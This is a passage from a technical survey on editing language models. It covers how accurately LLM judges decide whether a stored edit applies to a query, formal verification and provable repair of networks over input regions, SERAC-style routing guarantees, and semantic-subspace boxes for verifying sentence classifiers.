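The classifier's 97% is only slightly better than plain word matching, which reaches almost 95% on the same kind of question. Harder answers, such as Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, separate the methods better. On those, the classifier disagreed with the labels 13% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a human. Fine-tuning a language model to grade answers does not ensure good results. Two models trained this way, Auto-J and Prometheus, did worse than word matching on most of the ten test sets.

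More recent models have done well on related tasks, though the checks are small and none of them uses edits. Several report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labelled independently at their usual rates. If both raters say "yes" half the time, p_e is 0.5, so 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.8.

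In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), models judged whether two database entries describe the same thing. On 102 pairs, agreement (κ) with the consensus of two human raters was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. The raters recognised every matching pair but correctly gave low scores to only 82.7% of the non-matching ones, so a judge can agree closely with people and still accept pairs it should reject.

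Exact agreement can also be modest when approximate agreement is high. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had two Qwen2.5 models group five responses by meaning and compared the resulting scores with those of two experts on 100 lists. The scores matched exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. Approximate agreement isn't enough for an edit judge, which either applies the edit or doesn't.

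#### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistakes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. It rejected an answer the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one they rejected in 0.9%. That means it rejected 15% of the answers the raters thought correct and accepted about 3% of those they thought incorrect. With the same error rates, a judge deciding which inputs an edit covers would miss 15% of the in-scope inputs and wrongly include about 3% of the out-of-scope ones.

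Smaller models may be stricter judges. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, compared a small Qwen3 judge with a version almost sixty times its size. The two judges' accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but the small one tended to reject less obvious rewordings, which are the inputs a judge is supposed to add to a list of paraphrases.

Strictness varies among recent large models as well. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three models to check whether claims in AI search answers were supported. On a sample of about a hundred claims, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that a human annotator considered supported. Grok 4.1 Fast rejected only 6 of those but accepted 14 that the annotator considered unsupported. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Grok 4.1 Fast would therefore exchange wrong rejections for wrong acceptances, even with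 the same prompt.

#### The same question in other words

A model can be about equally accurate on two wordings of the same problems and still change its answers between them. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two equivalent versions of each problem, which asked them to draw conclusions from a chain of statements about what is in front of or behind what. GPT-5-mini got 70% of the originals and 72% of the equivalent versions right, but it got both versions right for only 54.6% of the problems and both wrong for 12.6%. For the remaining third, it got only one of the two versions right.

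GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were steadier. On chains of up to 128 items, both solved at least 94% of the original problems and gave matching answers to the two versions at least 87.9% of the time. Few edits need longer chains. Still, if a judge gave conflicting answers on even one problem in ten, the region it defined would have visible holes, because one wording of a question would be inside and an equivalent wording outside.

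### Shared words and small changes

Older entailment and paraphrase classifiers often relied on word overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test made of sentence pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. Classifiers that did well on standard entailment data usually got such pairs wrong. PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a collection of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, such as requests for flights from New York to Florida and from Florida to New York. Models trained on the existing paraphrase data got fewer than 40% of these pairs right. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised that to 85%, which suggests that the older data contained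 too few such pairs.

Similar cases still cause problems in semantic caches, which store the answer to a question and return it when a later question seems to mean the same thing. An edit judge does something close to this under the same-meaning criterion. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes the queries that a stored answer fully satisfies from those that the cache accepts, which correspond to S and R respectively. An added constraint, such as "in 1990" in a question about the prime minister, can change the answer while barely changing the question's embedding. A threshold then fails for the same reason as in the Portsmouth example.

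The right threshold can also vary with the questions. *KGCache* (2026) stores the facts retrieved for earlier questions and reuses them for similar ones. It needed a similarity threshold of 0.95 on one dataset but only 0.90 on another, because in the first dataset the reused facts never fully matched those a fresh search would have found.

Adding checks to an embedding comparison can greatly reduce false accepts. The system in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) compares embeddings first, then runs several tests of equivalence, all of which a query must pass. On 200 queries, it accepted 47 of the 54 it should have and none of the other 146. The embedding threshold alone would have accepted all 146. The seven misses were paraphrases that fell below that threshold, so they never reached the later tests. These results are encouraging,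 but the system's developers ran the test, and zero false accepts in 146 queries is still compatible with a false-accept rate of about 2%.

Misses are also harder to count than false accepts in a live system. A developer can estimate false accepts by checking a sample of the queries to which the system applied an edit. But *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) explains that a correct rejection and a miss look the same in the logs, and that telling them apart may require someone to compare the query with every stored entry. A judge that is too strict can therefore look excellent when developers rely on usage logs to evaluate it.

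### From full statements to questions and fragments

Besides questions, users type fragments of a few words, while entailment classifiers learn from complete sentences. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) had to compare unfinished sentences. They replaced their usual DeBERTa classifier with a prompted Mistral model because such sentences were unlike anything in DeBERTa's training. The switch was a precaution, so it doesn't show how many mistakes DeBERTa would have made.

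Another of their experiments does give error rates, for answers to questions about a passage. A language model combined each question and answer into a statement, and an entailment classifier decided whether the passage entailed it. Ilia and Aziz labelled 500 answers from each of four models by hand, with one person labelling each answer. The classifier DeBERTa agreed with 59–70% of the labels, and a second classifier, fine-tuned on deliberately difficult pairs, agreed with 54–66%. DeBERTa recognised only about a third of the answers labelled adequate.

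The task partly explains these low scores. The questions were ambiguous, and an answer counted as adequate if it was plausible on any reading, which is a looser standard than entailment. But the same mismatch may arise when judging edits, because a developer who uses an entailment classifier to decide whether an edit changes the answer to a question is also testing for something other than what they want to know.

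Converting questions into statements also introduces errors. In the same experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model matched 75–79% of the labels when it was given the question and answer directly, but only 70–74% when it was given the converted statement.

*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how errors in a conversion step can go unnoticed. Its system converts a question about business data into a structured query and reuses a stored result if that query matches an earlier one. Across 1,395 controlled queries, it never returned a result stored for a different structured query. Yet the conversion captured the meaning of only 28 of 63 deliberately difficult questions and 51.3% of 150 questions written by people. In the difficult set, 30 of the 35 failures were well-formed queries that meant something else. The matching step can't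 detect these mistakes because it compares only the structured queries.

### When people disagree

All these error rates assume that the human label is right. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected many judgements for each pair of sentences and found disagreements that persisted with more raters or more context. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each pair in the ChaosNLI dataset. Models were almost perfect on pairs that people agreed about and barely better than chance on pairs that people disagreed about.

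Arithmetic partly explains the second result. Suppose 70% of people say that a text follows from an edit and 30% say it does not. The best possible judge would answer yes and agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. If a fifth of the test pairs are like this and everyone agrees on the rest, no judge can exceed 94% agreement with one annotator on average. A majority vote of three people doesn't settle such a pair either. It would come out as yes only about 78% of the time, so a new panel could reverse the "correct" label.

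Studies of newer models find the same gap between agreeing with a majority and agreeing with a person. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) had OpenAI's o3 judge whether captions matched images, with three people labelling 4,000 entries. Its κ was 0.65 with the majority vote but 0.57–0.61 with the individual annotators, slightly below the 0.64–0.68 they reached with one another. In the audit of AI search answers, the three models agreed with one annotator on 90.1–95.0% of the claims and with another on 80.4–90.2%. The annotators labelled different claims, so the difference may come from the claims as well as the people. When both labelled the same 49 claims, they agreed on 87.8%.

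Models can also agree with one another more than people do. In *M-GATE* (2026), three models and three people rated the same 300 translations. The models gave exactly the same rating 59% of the time, and the people 51%. One model's ratings correlated more with another model's (about 0.83) than with one person's (about 0.65). High agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share mistakes.

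Questions with several readings are harder still. "Who is the PM?" is in scope of the edit about Boris Johnson if the user means the UK, but out of scope if the user means Canada. Current models often fail to spell out all the readings of a question. Saparina and Lapata report that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting wrote a correct query for every reading of only 16.0% of the questions in Ambrosia, a test set of ambiguous questions about databases. A far smaller model that they trained for the task managed 74.1%. Writing database queries is different from judging an edit's scope, but the result suggests that a general-purpose judge may settle on one reading without signalling that there are others.

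A single threshold can't distinguish disagreement among people from uncertainty in the judge. Suppose two inputs both score 0.6, one because 60% of people think the edit applies and the other because the judge is unsure about an input on which everyone agrees. The developer needs to decide whose reading to follow for the first input and needs a better judge for the second, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts both and one of 0.7 rejects both. The system could instead ask users what they mean when a score falls in a middle range, but that requires a judge whose scores reflect how divided people are. Nie and colleagues found that models from 2020 did not reproduce the spread of human labels.

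### Does any edit apply?

None of the figures so far directly measures the decision that SERAC's routing rule depends on, which is whether any stored edit applies to a query. Singh (2026) argues in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that the usual benchmarks can't measure it either. The paper is a single-author preprint that appears not to have been peer reviewed, but its main experiment is simple enough to follow in detail.

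Singh's editor, INLAY, leaves the base model unchanged and keeps each edit as a row in a table. For each query, INLAY can recite the stored answer, let the model reason over the evidence stored with the edit, or abstain and let the model answer as it did before. Singh ran the candidate actions on 1,689 queries from three datasets and recorded which ones gave the right answer. From these results, Singh could calculate how well a perfect router would do, which always picks an action that works if there is one.

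The perfect router and a fixed rule both answered 78.74% of the queries correctly, and they tied in all nine combinations of dataset and evidence format. The fixed rule never abstains. It recites the stored answer where possible and otherwise reasons over the evidence. Abstaining worked on only 19 queries, and another action also worked on each of them.

Every query in this test asks for the new answer to an edited fact. The unedited model will usually give the old answer, so a judge that abstains is almost certain to be wrong, while one that accepted every input would never be penalised. SERAC-style judges exist largely to reject inputs, and the test doesn't measure how well they do that.

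To create cases where abstaining is right, Singh removed the relevant edit from the table for half of the queries. Abstaining became the only correct action on 52 queries, and the gap between the perfect router and the fixed rule grew from zero to 0.042, or about four queries in a hundred. Nearly all of the gap came from the half whose edits were missing. As Singh acknowledges, 0.042 is of little use for predicting the gap in deployment. Questions about deleted edits are artificial, and real out-of-scope questions may be far more common or much easier to recognise.

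Singh overstates the problem in claiming that current benchmarks "cannot measure this decision at all". CounterFact also includes prompts about neighbouring facts, and Singh's appendix reports scores on them. With GPT-J-6B as the base model, INLAY applied its edits to 87% of paraphrases and preserved 83% of the neighbouring answers. Another editor, WISE, reached only 44% of the paraphrases but preserved 99.9% of the neighbouring answers. The two editors therefore strike quite different balances between misses and false accepts. Mitchell and colleagues likewise tested SERAC on out-of-scope questions chosen to resemble the edits. The problem lies in comparing judges only on questions about edited facts.

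Judges make more errors on harder negatives. RippleEdits, another benchmark, includes questions about the same subject but a different relation, such as where Johnson went to university after an edit about his office. On its test of whether models still answer such questions correctly after an edit, GPT-J-6B scored 0.170 unedited and 0.051 with INLAY, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.372 unedited and 0.170 with INLAY. The unedited models already missed many of these questions, and INLAY's false accepts cut their scores by more than half.

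#### Why a high score need not discriminate

INLAY's router used a second model, a verifier, to check whether a retrieved edit fitted the query. On MQuAKE-CF, one of the three datasets, this check lowered accuracy by up to 15.87 points. Singh first tried recalibrating the verifier's threshold, but the rate at which it wrongly approved edits fell only from 18.33% to 18.22%. Raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong edits already scored above 0.97.

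If a verifier gives 0.99 to the best candidate and 0.98 to four unrelated ones, it barely distinguishes the right edit from the wrong ones, even though each score looks confident by itself. Calibration alone doesn't fix this. If 98% of the pairs in a test are in scope, a judge that gives every pair 0.98 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which pairs are in scope. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either if it leaves their order unchanged.

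Singh then trained a small model on the pattern of scores across all the candidates, including the gap between the best two. On MQuAKE-CF, which Singh had kept out of its training, the model ranked a randomly chosen reliable retrieval above an unreliable one 95.6% of the time. Using it in the router raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the evidence formats. But the fixed rule did just as well without training, so the gain came from undoing the harm of the earlier checks, not from recognising when an edit applies.

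In a test with 400 stored edits, requiring the best candidate to outscore the runner-up by 0.15 raised the share of unrelated answers that INLAY preserved from 57% to 100%. With one stored edit, there is no runner-up, so the requirement has no effect and the judge has only its score for that edit and the query. Testing the judge on out-of-scope examples is then the only way to tell whether a high score indicates that the edit covers the query.

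## Can a proof cover every input the judge accepts?

Error rates describe how a judge does on sampled inputs, whereas a proof about an edit has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Once the judge J and the threshold t are fixed, the statement to prove about the edited model f′ is:

for every x, if J(e, x) ≥ t, then f′(x) meets the requirement.

A computer must be able to check the requirement. If the judge tests for sameness of meaning, every input it correctly accepts has the same answer. For the edit about Boris Johnson, the requirement can then be that "Boris" scores higher than every other first token. If the judge also accepts consequences, the right answer depends on the input. The answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is "the UK", so the formula must also specify the right answer to each question. For the jazz edit, the requirement might be that a sentiment classifier rates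 the reply as positive, which adds another model to the formula.

Inputs of any fixed length are finite in number, so a computer could in principle try them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty tokens, and checking a trillion of them per second would take about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years. Restricting the check to R doesn't help, because the judge would have to run on every string to find the ones it accepts.

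Some proofs cover all strings without listing them. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that a fixed text "overwhelms" a model, meaning that the output stays the same whatever string, up to a set length, follows the text. The computation grows roughly with the cube of that length, not exponentially. They tested the algorithm on a single-layer transformer. Overwhelming requires the added string to make no difference to the output, while an edit has to treat some strings differently from others.

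### Putting the judge inside the formula

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to state and check formulas like the one above for small networks. Their main example is a self-driving car that must slow down when a stop sign appears. Because nobody can write down in logic which arrangements of pixels are stop signs, they propose training a second network, g, to recognise them. The property then becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate". They call g a specification network and suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks. A judge can serve as the specification network for the concept "this edit applies to this question".

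Their assertion language writes a property in three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of which network computes which output, and a condition that must then hold. For an edit, it would look like this:

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f′(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← J(e, x₂)  {y₂ ≥ t → y₁ meets the requirement}

The opening condition gives both networks the same input. The middle part runs them, and the closing condition is the one to prove. Both conditions can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but they can't contain another "for every" or "there exists".

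To check such a property, Xie and colleagues translate the networks into constraints. Each neuron v gets a variable X_v for its output. Their experiments use ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. With an extra variable Y_v for the weighted sum, the constraints for one neuron are:

- Y_v = the sum of each input to v times its weight;
- if Y_v ≤ 0, then X_v = 0;
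- if Y_v > 0, then X_v = Y_v.

Together, the constraints for all the neurons are true exactly when the variables have the values that the network would compute. Adding a judge, which is also a network, adds more constraints of the same form, and the solver handles both networks in the same way.

The solver then looks for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfies the opening condition and every neuron's constraints but violates the closing condition. If none exists, the property holds for every input. If the solver finds one, the developer can see which input caused the failure.

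Suppose the input is a single number x, the judge is J(x) = ReLU(x) with t = 1, and the edited model is f′(x) = ReLU(2x − 1). The model must output at least 1 on every input the judge accepts. A counterexample would need x ≥ 1 for the judge to accept it and x < 1 for the output to be too small. No number satisfies both, so the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs the judge accepts. If the model had to output at least 1.5, the solver could return x = 1.1, which the judge accepts but which gives an output of only 1.2.

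Each ReLU is either on or off, so n of them can give up to 2ⁿ cases. A good solver can rule out many cases at once, but in the worst case the number it has to check still doubles with each added neuron.

A misprint reverses Theorem 1, the main theorem in Xie and colleagues' paper. In the printed version, a network satisfies the property if and only if the negated condition is satisfiable, so any counterexample would prove the property. "Satisfiable" should be "unsatisfiable", to match their description of the method elsewhere in the paper.

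#### What the solver found

Xie and colleagues built their verifier on Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks, and ran it on 2,200 tasks. The networks classified handwritten digits or German traffic signs. They had one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each, and the largest images were 28 by 28 pixels. Each task had a 30-minute time limit.

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
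|---|---|---|---|
| If a detector recognises a class, the classifier outputs that class | 50 | counterexamples, one timeout | proved every time |
| If an image resembles the training data, the classifier is confident in its label | 1,000 | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same output on every input | 50 | counterexamples | counterexamples |

Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to the training, which did nothing to make the networks satisfy the properties. They believe the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels. They offer no further evidence, and those 50 proofs are the only ones among the 2,200 tasks.

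### Taking the concepts from CLIP

Xie and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead used CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a text, in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. This lets a developer write properties in ordinary words. For example, if a classifier labels an image "truck", the concept "wheels" should be stronger in the image than "ears". To measure a concept's strength, they averaged CLIP's embeddings of several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and took the cosine similarity between that average and the image's embedding.

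Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from the classifier's internal image vectors to CLIP's, because encoding CLIP's entire image network as constraints would have made the problem far harder. They then only had to encode the classifier's last layer, and each check took at most a few seconds.

Because of the shortcut, the concept scores depend on how the classifier represents the image. In one example, CLIP correctly labels a photograph as a plane, but the classifier labels it as a ship. CLIP also chose "ship" when given the classifier's vector after it had passed through the map. An edit judge that used the edited model's internal vectors instead of the text would take less computation to verify, but it could repeat the model's mistakes in the same way.

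Mangal and colleagues say their proofs are sound only relative to what the concepts mean in CLIP. They tested that meaning first by writing 522 comparisons that ought to hold, such as ranking wheels above wings for trucks, and counting how often each held on labelled photographs. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons involving the concept "text". They then tried to prove only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images. A developer could vet an edit judge in the same way, though a judge that passes on a sample may still be wrong about other inputs that the proof covers.

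### When the judge accepts nothing

An "if … then" statement is true when nothing satisfies its "if" part. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. If no input reaches the threshold, there can be no counterexample, so the solver reports a proof for any edited model, even one that still gives the old answer to every question.

The 50 traffic-sign proofs could be vacuous. Their formula puts no condition on the input, so it covers every possible array of pixel values. Each detector had only 15 hidden neurons, and if one never answered "yes", the property would hold for any classifier. Xie and colleagues report neither the detectors' accuracy nor a check that each one accepts at least one input. High accuracy alone wouldn't rule out the problem, because if one image in ten shows the sign, a detector that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. The proofs may instead have succeeded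 because of the low resolution, but the published results aren't enough to tell. Asking the solver for an input on which the detector answers "yes" would settle this, with one more query per detector.

This check is even easier for an edit judge, because the developer can run it on the edit's own question and some paraphrases. But one accepted input is not enough to make a proof useful. Mangal and colleagues proved their comparisons over boxes in the classifier's vector space, each spanning the smallest to the largest value in every coordinate for a group of images. Smaller boxes generally gave smaller violations. Of the 21 smallest boxes for trucks and cars, three satisfied every comparison tested, but each contained only a single input. A proof over such a box is not vacuous, but it covers no more than one ordinary test.

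Raising the threshold t can only shrink R, which makes the formula easier to prove. A proof at t = 0.5 also holds at t = 0.9. A developer who finds a counterexample with a score of 0.7 can therefore exclude it by raising t to 0.8, without improving the model. To prevent this, developers should choose the threshold before they run the solver and report what share of known in-scope questions the judge accepts at that threshold.

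### When the judge accepts nonsense

"For every x" includes strings that no user would type. A judge is trained on real questions, so its training does little to determine its score for a string like "UK UK prime who Johnson is is". If that string scores 0.8, it belongs to R, and the formula requires the edited model to respond to it as if it were the question about the prime minister. The solver accepts any violation as a counterexample, and meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones.

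Xie and colleagues saw this happen with images. They checked whether a digit classifier was confident whenever it chose a label. Without a restriction on the images, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. They then restricted the property to images that an autoencoder reproduced closely. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and it usually does this poorly when the input is unlike its training data. The two counterexamples they show with this restriction are much easier to interpret.

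Mangal and colleagues also found "all inputs" too strong a demand, since most arrays of pixel values aren't meaningful images. They describe it as an unsolved problem to write a mathematical definition that includes every realistic input and no others.

For text, a second network N could score how natural a string is. The statement to prove would then be:

for every x, if N(x) ≥ s and J(e, x) ≥ t, then f′(x) meets the requirement.

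This would exclude much of the gibberish, but it might also exclude the misspelled questions and fragments that real users type, and the guarantee would then not cover those inputs. N also adds its neurons to the solver's problem.

Whether to exclude nonsense depends on the purpose of the edit. A garbled question about the prime minister has no correct answer, so a counterexample of that kind gives the developer little to fix. But if the edit is meant to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, an attacker may search for garbled strings that still produce them. The developer would then want the proof to cover the strings that a naturalness filter removes.

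### What provable repair takes as input

Verification checks an existing edit, while provable repair looks for new parameters that are guaranteed to satisfy a given property. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), the user supplies either a finite list of inputs or a finite set of bounded convex polytopes, together with linear constraints on the outputs. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a line segment, a polygon or a box.

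One of their examples is a digit classifier whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% when the images are foggy. The line segment between a clear image and its foggy version contains that image with every intermediate amount of fog. This segment is a one-dimensional polytope, and every point on it should get the same label.

In an ordinary ReLU network, changing a weight affects both which neurons are on and what the network computes from them. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The repair changes only the second copy, which computes the output. The output then changes linearly with the weights of any one layer, so finding the smallest change that satisfies the constraints is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers.

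The method covers a whole polytope by dividing it into pieces on which the network is linear. If the constraints hold at the corners of a piece, they hold everywhere inside it, so checking finitely many corners covers infinitely many inputs. But the expected number of pieces can grow like mⁿ for a network with m neurons and a polytope with n dimensions. With 1,000 neurons, there would be about a million pieces in two dimensions and 10³⁰ in ten. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the pieces for polytopes with one or two dimensions, while the vector for a single token in BERT-base has 768 dimensions.

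*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) removed the need to list the pieces. The method bounds the output over the whole input polytope, treating the new weights as unknowns. A linear program then finds weights that keep these bounds inside an allowed output polytope. Tao and Thakur repaired image classifiers with 17.2 million and 51.9 million parameters, and a 12-layer BERT model that classifies sentence sentiment.

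For BERT, the input regions were tiny boxes around individual sentences. The boxes extended 0.0001 in each direction for a set of 66 sentences and 0.0005 for another set of 26. After each repair, the model provably gave the right label throughout every box. Its accuracy on the full test set fell from 84.07% to 83.52% in one case and 82.42% in the other. Both sets contained only sentences that the verifier could handle at that box size, so the results don't show that the method would work for an arbitrary sentence.

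#### Why a judged region does not fit

A judged region is neither a short list of inputs nor a polytope. If the judge were a ReLU network that took vectors as input, R would be a union of polytopes, at most one for each piece on which the judge is linear. There could be an enormous number of them, and some could be unbounded. Most current judges are transformers, which are not piecewise linear, so their regions can have curved boundaries.

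SERAC's Embed classifier only seems to avoid this problem. It accepts every input whose vector lies within about 0.83 of the edit's vector, but that ball is in the classifier's own output space, and a repair method needs the region in the edited model's input space. We would have to work backwards through the entire classifier to translate one into the other.

The output constraints are also a problem, because Tao and Thakur's 2024 method uses a single output polytope for all the inputs in a region. This works if every input should get "Boris" as its first token, but not if the region also contains questions about the edit's consequences. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that users can't always state what they want as a formal property, and give chatbot safety as an example.

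#### Large models, short lists

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies to larger or more general language models, but its guarantees cover listed inputs. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models to impose strict constraints on their gradients, which people use to explain how much each word contributed to a prediction. The constraints hold at a given set of inputs, and Tao and Thakur leave polytopes to future work.

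*WARP* (2026) aims to guarantee the correct result on every sample in the repair set while changing a transformer's inner layers. According to the paper, earlier provable repair of transformers focused on the final classification layer, which typically has only two to five outputs. *FORGE* repairs models that generate text by changing the last layer, which turns an internal vector into a score for each token. If that vector stays fixed, the scores depend linearly on the layer's weights, so a solver can guarantee that the top-ranked token stays on top at protected positions in the repair samples. A new question would produce different internal vectors, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

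Proofs that cover whole regions are still limited to much smaller models. The 51.9-million-parameter image classifier is less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-J-6B, an old language model. The 2025 proof over all added strings used one transformer layer. An edit's target formula would be even harder to prove, because the solver has to handle the judge as well as the edited model. None of these methods comes close to proving it for a current language model and a transformer judge. One response is to replace R with simple shapes around embedded sentences. Verifiers can handle these shapes, but the shapes may not match the judge's region.

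### Guarantees by routing

It is much easier to guarantee what happens outside R if the judge is part of the deployed system, as it is in SERAC. With a single edit e, and h as the component that applies it, SERAC's routing rule is

F(x) = h(e, x) if J(e, x) ≥ t, and F(x) = f(x) otherwise.

For every x outside R, F(x) = f(x) by definition. This proves "unchanged outside R" without a solver, for networks of any size and for all 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. The proof holds however J works, even if its scores make no sense, as long as the system uses the same judge and threshold that define R. If an editor altered the model's parameters instead, a developer would have to prove separately that the change has no effect outside R, because the altered parameters process every input.

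Singh's INLAY offers the same guarantee. It uses a gate to check whether an edit applies, and when the gate doesn't trigger, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the base model's. Deleting an edit's row from INLAY's table removes the edit completely, which is useful when a law requires information to be deleted.

The guarantee holds only if the software follows the whole routing rule, so developers need to test the program as well. Singh audited INLAY's code and found a bug that let some queries bypass the gate, which left one safeguard inactive in the runs that produced the published results. According to Singh, fixing the bug didn't change any headline number by more than noise.

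Routing can sometimes guarantee the behaviour inside R too. To apply an edit, INLAY can raise the score of each token in the stored answer until that token is selected. If the system always does this for inputs the judge accepts, every input in R gets the stored answer. When an edit should always produce the same response, such as a fixed refusal to discuss some topic, this guarantees that the target formula holds throughout R, without a solver. But for questions about an edit's consequences, the stored answer can be wrong, as it was for the lookup baseline. If a language model writes the answer instead, as in SERAC, routing guarantees that the question reaches that model but not that the answer is right.

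Neither guarantee gives information about the true scope S. If the judge wrongly accepts "Who was the UK PM in 1990?", the system applies the edit and may answer "Boris Johnson". This doesn't violate "unchanged outside R", because the question is inside R. If the judge wrongly rejects a question in S, the same guarantee ensures that the user gets the old, wrong answer.

If the judge rejects every input, F is identical to f, so the guarantee "unchanged outside R" holds for every input but the edit never takes effect. A judge that accepts everything leaves no inputs outside R, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Real judges fall between these extremes, and the guarantee can hold for them even when the edit does damage. For example, if INLAY's gate worked as designed, all the neighbouring CounterFact questions whose answers INLAY changed were inside R, so those changes didn't violate the guarantee.

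## What is lost when judged sentences become a region of vectors?

Verifiers can handle a box of vectors, but not yet a region defined by judgments about sentences. Casadio and colleagues tried to draw such boxes to reflect meaning as well as distance, though for small sentence classifiers rather than edited language models. One classifier recognises questions that ask whether a chatbot is human, which proposed laws would require the chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to decline.

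Each classifier judges sentences for one fixed topic, so many of the findings also apply to edits. Casadio and colleagues suggest placing the classifier in front of a language model and sending the questions it accepts to a rule-based system with controlled answers, much as SERAC routes queries. A proof that the classifier accepts a whole box of vectors rules out misses inside that box, but it doesn't cover the system's answers.

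### From a sentence to a box

The method has five steps:

1. Reword a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" Simple rules add typos, delete, repeat or reorder words, change the tense or insert a negation. A language model (Polyjuice or Vicuna-13b) rephrases the whole sentence.
2. Run the original and its rewordings through an embedding model. In the main experiments, the classifier receives each sentence as a vector of 30 numbers.
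3. Draw a box around these vectors, from the smallest to the largest value in each dimension. If the vectors lie along a diagonal, an upright box is mostly empty, so the method first rotates the data to line up with the axes.
4. Train the classifier on the boxes. At each step, search a box for a vector that the classifier gets badly wrong, and adjust the classifier to get it right.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the intended label to every vector in the box.

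Casadio and colleagues call a box made this way a semantic subspace. They compare it with a distance box, which extends equally far from one sentence's vector along every dimension. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the vectors, would fit more tightly than either. But the time to compute it for p points in m dimensions can grow as p to the power m/2. For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, that is 7¹⁵, or almost five trillion. A box needs only 30 minimums and 30 maximums.

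The proof covers the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons and about 4,100 weights, but not the 22-million-parameter embedding model that turns sentences into vectors. Most vectors correspond to no sentence, and a vector inside the box may come from a sentence with the wrong meaning. Both problems are part of what Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap.

### How much language a box contains

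A verification result usually comes with one number, the share of boxes that the verifier proved. Casadio and colleagues argue that this isn't enough and add two more. For boxes S₁ to S_l, the three measures are:

- Verifiability: the number of boxes proved, divided by l.
- Generalisability: the share of a set of test sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one box.
- Embedding error: the number of boxes that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class, divided by l.

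The table gives the first two for classifiers not trained on boxes, using the ERAN verifier. The semantic boxes come from word-level changes to the chatbot questions and Polyjuice's rephrasings of the medical questions.

| Boxes | Chatbot: proved | Chatbot: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
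| Distance 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Semantic, one per sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box for the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest boxes are easy to verify but nearly useless. On the medical data, 989 of them together contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings, so most proofs covered infinitely many vectors but perhaps only one sentence each. A developer who considered only verifiability would choose these boxes.

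Semantic boxes do better than distance boxes on both measures, but by different amounts on the two datasets. On the chatbot questions, they contained 48% of the rewordings, compared with 38% for distance boxes of about the same volume. On the medical questions, they contained only 28 more sentences than the distance boxes, although they were 200 times larger on average. Their main advantage on the medical questions is that ERAN could verify half of them, compared with one in twenty distance boxes.

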